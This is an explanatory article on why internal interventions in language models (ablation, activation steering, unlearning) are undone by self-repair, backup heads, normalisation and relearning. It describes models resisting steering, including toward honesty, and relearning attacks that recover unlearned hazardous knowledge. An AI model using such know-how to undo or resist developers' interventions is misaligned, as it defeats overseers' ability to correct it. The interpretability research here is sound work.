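# Why interventions on a language model's internal features get undone, and where to intervene instead

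## What it means for an internal intervention to be undone

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training fixes for all inputs, and its activations, which are numbers it computes afresh for each input. Most attempts to change a model's behaviour go through its instructions or training data. Some researchers instead intervene inside the model by deleting a component to see what changes, pushing the activations in a chosen direction, or adjusting the weights until the model no longer shows some piece of knowledge.

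These interventions often do less than expected, or wear off. Later parts of the network compensate for a deleted component, a model steered off its topic returns to it a few sentences later, and knowledge that seemed gone comes back after a little more training. These effects have several different causes.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of them that most research on interventions uses. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned vector for that token. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. In the compact form that appears in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), one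 layer does this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes the activations of many neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading in what an earlier layer wrote and writing out its negative.

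After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its size, then multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples its next token from them. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logit as the sum of one contribution from every head, one from every MLP and one from the original token. These contributions are not fully independent, because the divisor depends on all of them. If someone removes a large contribution, the divisor usually shrinks and every remaining contribution grows, which can compensate slightly for the removal even if no other component changes its output. Researchers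 can avoid this effect by holding the divisor at its original value.

A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit representing that direction, that tracks a recognisable property of the input or output, whereas heads and neurons are parts of the network itself. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of many learned directions. Training penalises reconstruction error and large feature activations, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures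 of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The same SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Editing an SAE feature does not change the unexplained part, which may be up to 35% of the variance. Researchers also have not settled on the right unit to edit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

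### Ablation, steering and unlearning

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative: zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input (resample ablation). A much-studied example uses GPT-2 small, an early open model, and the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model produce "Mary". On prompts of this kind, the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by an average of 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but this margin changed by only 0.28.

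Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The formula is h′ = h + λv, where h is the activation vector, v the direction and λ the strength. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) explains that the direction usually comes from the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, or from SAE features that respond differently to them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added a direction for body positions to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, while asking it how to calculate a probability. The model's answer began with standing, sitting and lying down.

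Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, particular knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim as removing the influence of a chosen set of data, the forget set, while preserving performance on everything else. A separate retain set helps to protect and check that performance. A simple method, gradient difference, trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set at the same time. If the forget set contains the year the World Health Organization began, the model can no longer give 1948 as the answer after a successful run.

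A model can stop showing a fact without having lost it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a strict test of whether the fact is gone. Suppose the true founding year had been 1949 and the original model had learned that. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between that world and ours. Formally, the mutual information between the answer and the weights after unlearning is zero. A model that has merely stopped giving the answer fails this test, because some later procedure could still recover the answer.

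### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Judging that an ablation was partly undone requires a figure for what it would have done otherwise. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes this figure from the theory of causal inference. A component's direct effect is what it contributes straight to the output, with every other component held at its value in the intact run. Its total effect is the change in the output when a researcher alters the component and lets everything after it respond. The total effect of a deletion is often smaller than the direct effect, even though the deletion also deprives later components of an input they use. McGrath and colleagues named this pattern the Hydra effect.

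Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer and other parts of the network add 1.0. A later part subtracts 0.3 times the component's signal, or 0.6, so the intact logit is 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 2.4. Deleting the component removes both its 2.0 and the 0.6 subtraction that depends on it, which leaves a logit of 1.0. The logit has fallen by 1.4 rather than the 2.0 expected from the direct effect alone, so 0.6 of the loss was repaired.

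Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair by the same subtraction, as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect, which here is −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6. In their example, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair is negative when deleting a helpful component lowers the logit by more than its direct effect. This means later parts of the model work worse without the component's signal, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Because self-repair is a net figure, a value near zero can mean either that nothing responded or that repair and breakage cancelled out.

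The later part in the toy case is a counterweight. It already opposed the component in the intact model, and that opposition disappeared when the component was removed. A backup, by contrast, has little effect while the component is present and much more once it is gone. With suitable numbers, the two give the same result.

| Contribution to the logit | Counterweight: intact | Counterweight: component deleted | Backup: intact | Backup: component deleted |
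|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Other parts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later part | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

In both cases, the logit falls by 1.4 and self-repair is 0.6. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) objects to standard practice because a deletion gives only a single point, which can't show whether a later component switched on or was responding in proportion all along. Turning the original component down by half, instead of deleting it, would distinguish the two. The counterweight would then subtract 0.3, and the logit would fall by 0.7, half of 1.4. A backup that stays off until the signal vanishes would do nothing, so the logit would fall by the full 1.0.

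This distinction also affects what "undone" means. With a counterweight, the component's net contribution was 1.4 from the start, and the 2.0 measured only one path through the network, so nothing has compensated for the intervention. With a backup, something new has taken the component's place. An intervention meant to lower the logit by 2.0 falls 0.6 short either way, but only in the backup case is there a replacement to find and remove as well.

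### One forward pass

All of this happens within a single forward pass, the computation that runs from the input tokens to one set of probabilities. Every connection in it leads from an earlier layer to a later one, at the same token position or a later position. The counterweight can therefore cancel part of the component's output after it is written, but it cannot change what the component writes. McGrath and colleagues describe some late MLP layers as having a negative-feedback effect, but a forward pass contains no feedback in the strict sense because it has no cycle, unlike a thermostat system, where the heater warms the room and the warmth switches off the heater. The later layers compensate downstream for what earlier ones wrote. A strategy that works by cutting loops, such as removing a feedback vertex set (a set of nodes whose removal leaves a network without cycles), therefore does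 not apply.

We measure durability by comparing the total effect with the direct effect, or by calculating self-repair as a share of the direct effect, which is 30% in the toy case. For steering, the corresponding measure is how much of the added vector remains at later layers, since those layers can weaken it before it reaches the output.

Safety research depends on these measurements. Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers use ablation to find the circuit behind a behaviour, apportion responsibility among components and check whether unlearning has worked. If a team deletes heads it suspects of producing deceptive answers and sees almost no change, it cannot conclude that the heads were irrelevant. Gong and colleagues point out that measurements on the intact model can underrate both the primary heads, because other heads cover their loss, and the backup heads, because they are not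 yet compensating for anything.

### The text the model writes

After each forward pass, a language model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer input. Within a pass, a middle layer's computation can affect only the layers above it. But that computation can influence which token is sampled, and the token then enters at the bottom of the network on the next pass and can affect the same middle layer. If steering produces an off-topic sentence, that sentence becomes part of the input, and later tokens can respond to it even while the steering continues.

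McKenzie and colleagues measure this with a second model as judge. The judge splits each steered response wherever the model openly starts again ("wait, that's not right") and scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the question and avoids the steered topic. The multi-attempt rate is the share of responses with at least two attempts, and the conditional improvement rate is the share of those whose last attempt scores higher than the first. Their product is the rate of endogenous steering resistance, the share of all responses in which the model restarted and did better. For Llama-3.3-70B, the multi-attempt rate was 7.4% and the resistance rate was 3.8%, so about half of the responses with a restart improved. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Open recovery is uncommon by this measure, which misses any response that returns to the question without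 saying so.

According to the paper, this kind of resistance could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations. It could equally work against a developer who steers the model towards honesty or away from harm, because the model cannot distinguish the developer's intervention from the attacker's.

### Further training

Training is a loop in which the weights produce outputs, a loss function scores them, and the optimiser changes the weights to improve the score. An unlearned model that is trained further may relearn what was removed, sometimes even from unrelated data. Unlearning is usually meant to keep knowledge of, say, pathogens or cyberattacks from people who would misuse it, but anyone with a copy of the weights can train them further. A developer may also undo the unlearning by accident while adapting the model to another task. *Large Language Model Unlearning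 Under the Microscope* (2025) covers both situations and finds that retraining on data similar to the forget set (the data the model was meant to unlearn) reverses more of the unlearning than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks does.

Researchers measure durability in several ways, and the results can disagree. One measure counts the training steps or tokens a model needs to regain its old performance. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no natural baseline. If accuracy returns after 500 steps, it is unclear whether the knowledge was hidden or the model relearned it from scratch. Some methods also score well on this measure without removing any knowledge, because they slow down fine-tuning in general.

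They instead divide the forgotten facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other, then retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. The retraining cannot teach the tested facts, so any that return must still have been in the weights. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, retraining brought back at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, for every method they tried that left other abilities largely intact. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the recovery rate would be well above zero even if unlearning had removed the facts.

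*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that accuracy after the attack is also a more reliable measure of robustness than the rise in accuracy during it. Suppose method A cuts accuracy to 30% and retraining raises it to 55%, while method B cuts it to 45% and retraining raises it to 60%. Accuracy rises less with B, by 15 points instead of 25, but the attacker ends up with a more accurate model.

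Most of these difficulties are easier to handle with a comparison model that never saw the forgotten data. Dorna and colleagues train such a model and an unlearned one on the forget set, then divide the comparison model's gain by the unlearned model's gain, capping the ratio at 1. They use this ratio to grade metrics for unlearning. On one common metric, which counts overlapping words, the ratio was 0.48, meaning that many unlearned models relearned the material faster than a model trained on it for the first time. A comparison model also guards against mistaking new learning for recovery. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), even training on the retain set alone may teach a model about the forget set when it never had that knowledge.

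With that baseline, even a simple token count is informative. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much biology text small models trained on Wikipedia needed to match an ordinary model's biology performance. After a standard unlearning method, a model needed 13 million tokens, while models trained from the start without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million.

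## How other components cover for an ablated one

Researchers first observed self-repair in 2022, while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence. The 2022 to 2024 studies that established it used models that are now old and mostly small, and later work has revised some of their figures.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines prompts like the one about Mary, John and the drink, where the right answer is the indirect object. It attributes most of the model's behaviour on these prompts to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others pass this information to the last position, where it turns attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

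To check whether they had missed any name mover heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This erases who did what but keeps the sentence structure. The average logit margin between the two names, originally 3.56, fell by only 5%. Gong and colleagues found a drop of 11% on their own prompts (0.28 out of 2.57).

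After the name movers were removed, other heads began writing "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues took the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. All eight were already active in the intact model: four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The backups matter a good deal once the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues found that removing all eleven heads, name movers and backups together, did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

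### How much of the loss comes back

A year later, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and on a different task. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements with the last part missing. In one, the missing part is the sport Honus Wagner plays professionally (baseball). For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements to average out the noise. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

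McGrath and colleagues measured how much ablating a layer changed the top token's logit, which is the layer's total effect. They compared this with the layer's direct effect, which they got by passing its output straight through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. In most layers the two barely correlated, and the total effect was usually smaller. To find out why, they recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 acted as a backup and contributed substantially more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering that logit now lowered it less, which also pushed it back up.

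At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers did more of the compensating, whereas after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the removed direct effect accounted for 92% of its variance. The comparison is less informative at either end of the network, because early layers work through later ones and so have almost no direct effect to restore, while the last layers have little after them that could compensate.

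The 70% figure comes from deleting whole layers on one kind of factual prompt. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead and used ordinary text, up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large public training set. Since a head contributes little on most tokens, they focused on the 2% where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in every model family they tried. The amount varied with no simple pattern, from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where the model predicted the token better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of removing it. Researchers therefore can't use an average like 70% to correct an individual measurement.

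### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the heads that showed repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model the attention and MLP parts of a layer run side by side, so the only step after a last-layer head is the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda worked out what this step does on its own. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in the logit is

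Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 12, and removing it shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The second term is −0.51, slightly more than the head's own contribution. But the first term adds 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, because everything else in the stream now counts for 2% more. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

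LayerNorm's divisor tends to shrink when a component is removed, because components often write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the residual stream, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text doesn't lengthen it again. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, 99% when it was replaced with an average, and 100% when it was set to zero. Zeroing a head can shrink the divisor so much that a logit rises even though the head had been raising it.

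Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication, which is reasonable because on some tokens the rescaling is many times larger than the direct effect, so they capped each token's share at 100% before averaging. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

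Later measurements attribute less of the response to renormalisation. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% in the cases they audited. They altered only one or two MLP neurons at a time, which probably has little effect on the norm of the residual stream. The importance of normalisation seems to depend heavily on how much a researcher removes and what replaces it.

### Neurons and heads that were already subtracting

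Rushing and Nanda traced the MLP response to individual neurons. They removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, identified the neuron that did most to restore the correct token's logit. Usually this neuron lowered that logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. They call these counterweights erasure neurons, and they call this reduction in their effect anti-erasure.

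A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate most depends on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also make small changes that largely cancel out, so deleting a few erasure neurons would not generally remove this kind of repair.

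The two negative name movers are a clearer case. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, across general text. In the opening "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word only because it has already appeared. At "and", the head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love". Its output then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

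The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 96%, the head attends most strongly to whichever token the residual stream currently predicts. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does apart from this mechanism, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output remained.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the negative heads respond to predictions that other components have made. With the name movers in place, the residual stream strongly predicts "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and push its logit down. When the name movers are ablated, that prediction is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less and the logit recovers some of what it lost. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change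 in direct effect across all the later heads.

The backup name movers respond in the opposite way. When the name movers are ablated, the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it themselves. It is less clear what triggers this. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backups' input the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary". This changed most backups very little, so some other part of that output must be suppressing them.

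The negative heads also compensate for each other. If a researcher removes the layer 10 head, the prediction reaches the layer 11 head at full strength, and the layer 11 head suppresses it more.

### Less repair in larger models

The most recent accounting separates these contributions on a single task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the two-name sentences and ablated what they call retrieval heads, a broader group that includes heads like the name movers. They divide the outcome exactly:

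fall in margin = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

After the ten strongest such heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of that by suppressing less, and the backup response accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The backup term covers every other head and MLP layer, so it would include the effect of any erasure neurons.

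They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, removing a contribution of about 0.8 logits from each. A negative fall means the margin rose above its original value.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
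| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models more than made up for the damage, while the two largest made up for about a third of it. A second family of models, OPT, showed the same trend. Part of the reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy-suppression heads hold the margin down by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models overshoot. In the four smallest, the margin rises above its final value partway through the network and later layers pull it back down, whereas in the two largest it peaks at the output. In the four models they followed through training, overshoot and suppression broadly develop together, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

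The backup response also shrinks, though the backup heads are still present. At 12B, the later heads restored a net 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30, so the response of those heads was clearly supporting the answer. Other heads may have offset that response, which would explain the small net figure, but nobody has yet tested this.

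Model size can't fully explain how much of the loss is restored. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, while the Pythia model of almost the same size restored 32%. The two studies used different models and tasks and removed different amounts, so neither figure is a good guess for a current frontier model, which is far larger than either model.

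### Attention that moves to a duplicate

All the repair described so far happens after the ablated component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind that happens inside the attention head. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, then puts the resulting scores through a softmax to get its attention weights. The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so lowering one must raise others.

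Suppose an attention head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If a researcher ablates the first position's attention score, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If the researcher ablates both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. A researcher who ablates one score at a time would therefore see no effect from either, even though the two together determine the output.

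Methods that use gradients have the same problem. Many researchers estimate importance from gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change, because ablating every connection in a large model takes too long. The gradient of an output z with respect to the score a of position j is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is a position's weight and g is how strongly the output depends on that weight. In the example, the first two positions have the same g, so their difference is zero, and the third has no weight. The gradient therefore vanishes for both of the scores that matter. Any earlier component that helped to direct the head's attention, through the queries or keys, then looks less important than it is.

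Edin and colleagues searched for this pattern among the most important 1% of attention weights in several models with up to 9 billion parameters. They counted a case when at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose to keep the number of examples manageable. More convincingly, ablating the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

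Edin and colleagues' remedy is a method called GIM, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network. It recomputes a flatter softmax, so that positions with different values enter the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes. It also freezes the normalisation divisor and corrects for double counting where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. On a standard benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best earlier method that had results on every task. On a second metric, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, it did about as well as the earlier method. When they switched off each correction in turn on a related set of tests, removing the softmax correction usually made the least difference. So although softmax repair is common, it may distort importance scores less than the other effects do.

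### Why a model would have this ability

Models cope surprisingly well with losing heads, given that nobody ablates them in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. But dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla also compensates for ablated components and was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can tolerate the loss.

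Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer improves a provisional prediction carried in the stream, and several heads in different layers can make the same improvement. The earliest of these heads makes it, and its output signals to later heads that the improvement is no longer needed. If a researcher deletes that head, the improvement is still missing when the stream reaches the next capable head, which then makes it. Repair would then be a side effect of how work is divided among the layers.

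Some evidence supports this. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in the intact model. They also start copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. And some heads contribute less if a researcher first adds their own output to their input. But other heads do not seem to cover for those that look back one token or continue a repeated sequence, perhaps because every prompt requires them.

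Compensation looks more like a by-product than something models learn in order to repair themselves. Normalisation and softmax compensate through plain arithmetic. Copy suppression normally stops the model from repeating words with too much confidence. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that most apparent repair is opposition that was already present and weakens in proportion to the signal. The backup name movers fit this view less easily. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads do little to oppose the right name in the intact model and start to promote it once the name movers are ablated.

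### What an ablation can still measure

A small change after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. McGrath and colleagues warn that other components are more likely to cover for an important one, so ablation is more likely to understate the components that matter most. A large change is better evidence that a component matters, but it can also mislead, because the ablation may have put the network into a state that no real input produces.

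Researchers looking for a circuit can often tolerate this error, because they mainly need to sort components into those that belong and those that don't. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even if ablation badly underestimates one of them, it will usually still stand out. The sorting fails when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the three name movers, and for components near the cut-off.

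Better ablation methods remove part of the problem. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation divisor and avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the residual stream most. They also suggest cutting a component's path to particular destinations instead of deleting its output everywhere. Backup components still respond to the missing signal, however carefully a researcher removes it.

Backups also make it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. When Wang and colleagues ran their 26-head circuit on its own, it achieved 87% of the full model's margin. But a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative heads did about as well, so good performance could not show that either circuit was complete. They then removed the same heads from both the 26-head circuit and the full model and checked whether the margins still matched. The margins matched for randomly chosen sets of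 heads and for each known class. However, a targeted search found sets whose removal made the margins differ by as much as 3.09 logits, when the original margin was 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so testing heads one at a time or by known function would have missed them.

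## Whether compensation can be predicted, and removing backups together

If other components compensate for an ablated one, a researcher could try to find them and remove them at the same time. Two studies from 2026 suggest different ways of finding them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation is a fixed response that already operates in the intact model, so a researcher can measure it and partly predict it. Gong and colleagues look for components that become important only once others are gone. The two studies' measurements agree more than these descriptions suggest.

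### The dose of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models to judge short factual statements true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one came from each of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one fact. The researchers kept only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, and measured how far the logit of the right verdict exceeded that of the wrong one.

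In each model, replacing the activations of the one or two most important MLP neurons with their activations on the partner statement shrank the margin by 53% to 57%. On average, the models still gave the right verdict.

How much an ablation removes depends on the value that replaces the original activation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 2, favours neither verdict. For any replacement value v, the dose is

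λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. On the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2. Leaving the neuron at 3 gives a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and giving it the partner's value gives −1.

Zero ablation is meant to delete the neuron's signal, but here it does not. On the true statement, it gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and pushes the neuron well past its value on a false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +2, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of +2 and makes it signal "false" twice as strongly as usual.

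Replacing the activation with its average works better, because the average usually lies near the midpoint. But the formula divides by Δ, so a pair whose two activations are close together can still receive a large dose, up to 5.1 in these experiments. The effect of resample ablation is close to random, because it depends on which statement supplies the replacement. If the original statement is true, a replacement from another true statement leaves its signal roughly unchanged, while one from a false statement reverses it. Some of the scatter in earlier measurements of self-repair may therefore have arisen because researchers unknowingly applied a different dose to each prompt.

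### Contribution as a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later units contribute to the verdict at each dose. A unit here is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head's output, or a direction that combines several of these. They set the core to the chosen dose, gave the later unit the activation it has on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. (The partner statement gets the mirror-image dose, so both stay equally far from the midpoint.) A positive contribution E supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, the range that ordinary inputs produce, they found approximately

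E(λ) = own + γλ

The first number, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. The second, γ, is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a positive γ are relays, which pass on the core's signal, and units with a negative γ are counterweights.

One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. In the intact model, it lowers the margin by the sum of the two, 0.79 logits. With the core at its midpoint, it lowers the margin by only 0.39, so the margin recovers 0.40 logits. At a dose of −1, its contribution is about zero. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see 0.40 logits of self-repair and might think the neuron had reacted to the damage.

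Of the 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven showed no clear response and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers had chosen units whose output makes words like "true", "wrong" and "fake" more or less likely, so the mix of counterweights and relays could be quite different in the rest of the network.

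To check whether the units respond in proportion to the dose or switch on only at larger doses, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models again at +½ and −½. The lines' predictions differed from the new measurements by a median of 9% of each unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that most of these units don't switch sharply, but weaker evidence that their response follows a straight line. Linear interpolation between the two nearest measurements predicted the half doses better than the fitted line did, and a gentle curve did better still. The response flattens beyond a dose of −1, so the line can't be used to predict the effect of a very strong intervention.

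The same units compensate in the base models, before instruction tuning, and they restore a larger share of the lost margin there. In Qwen, for example, they restored 22% to 27%, compared with 9% to 10% after tuning. The coupling therefore seems to come from pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

These results all come from one true/false task, measured at a single token position. It is an open question whether the same rule describes compensation when a model writes freely.

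### What the weights show in advance

If γ is a property of the trained network, the weights should contain some trace of it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core adds to the residual stream with the vectors each later unit uses to read from it. Units whose reading vectors aligned best with the core's output tended to have the largest γ in absolute value. The rank correlation ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. A researcher could therefore shortlist likely compensators without running the model.

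The shortlist doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, because the comparison doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative. It also misses any influence that works by changing where a head attends. The alignment tracks a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks γ, so it may partly pick out units that matter to the verdict anyway.

The researchers repeated the exercise on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where the later units are attention heads. The size of γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with alignment to a head's query weights, but no clear relationship with alignment to its key or value weights. This suggests that the name movers affect later heads mainly by changing where they attend, which fits the earlier observation that backup heads attend more to "Mary" once the name movers are removed. The comparison included only ten heads,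 though.

### Ablating again after the first removal

Gong and colleagues make no attempt to predict compensation from the weights. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of primary components that the researcher already knows about. It ablates every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set removed, and ranks them by

score = size of effect with the primary set removed − size of effect in the intact model

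Suppose ablating a head has an effect of 0.50 in both conditions. The head is important, but it scores 0. If another head's effect rises from 0.01 to 0.09, as expected of a backup, it scores 0.08.

The size of an effect is the variance of the change in logit across all tokens, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. If two tokens each have a probability of one half and an ablation lowers one logit by 1, the variance is 0.25. If the ablation lowers both by 1, the probabilities don't change and the variance is 0. The score covers the model's whole prediction and can be computed without knowing the right answer.

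They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. Imagine an output equal to

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is 1 when the backup is present and 0 when it is absent. In the intact model, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup does nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A component that has no connection to the output gives exactly the same readings. Once the primary set is gone, the output equals b, so removing the backup takes it from 1 to 0 while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing.

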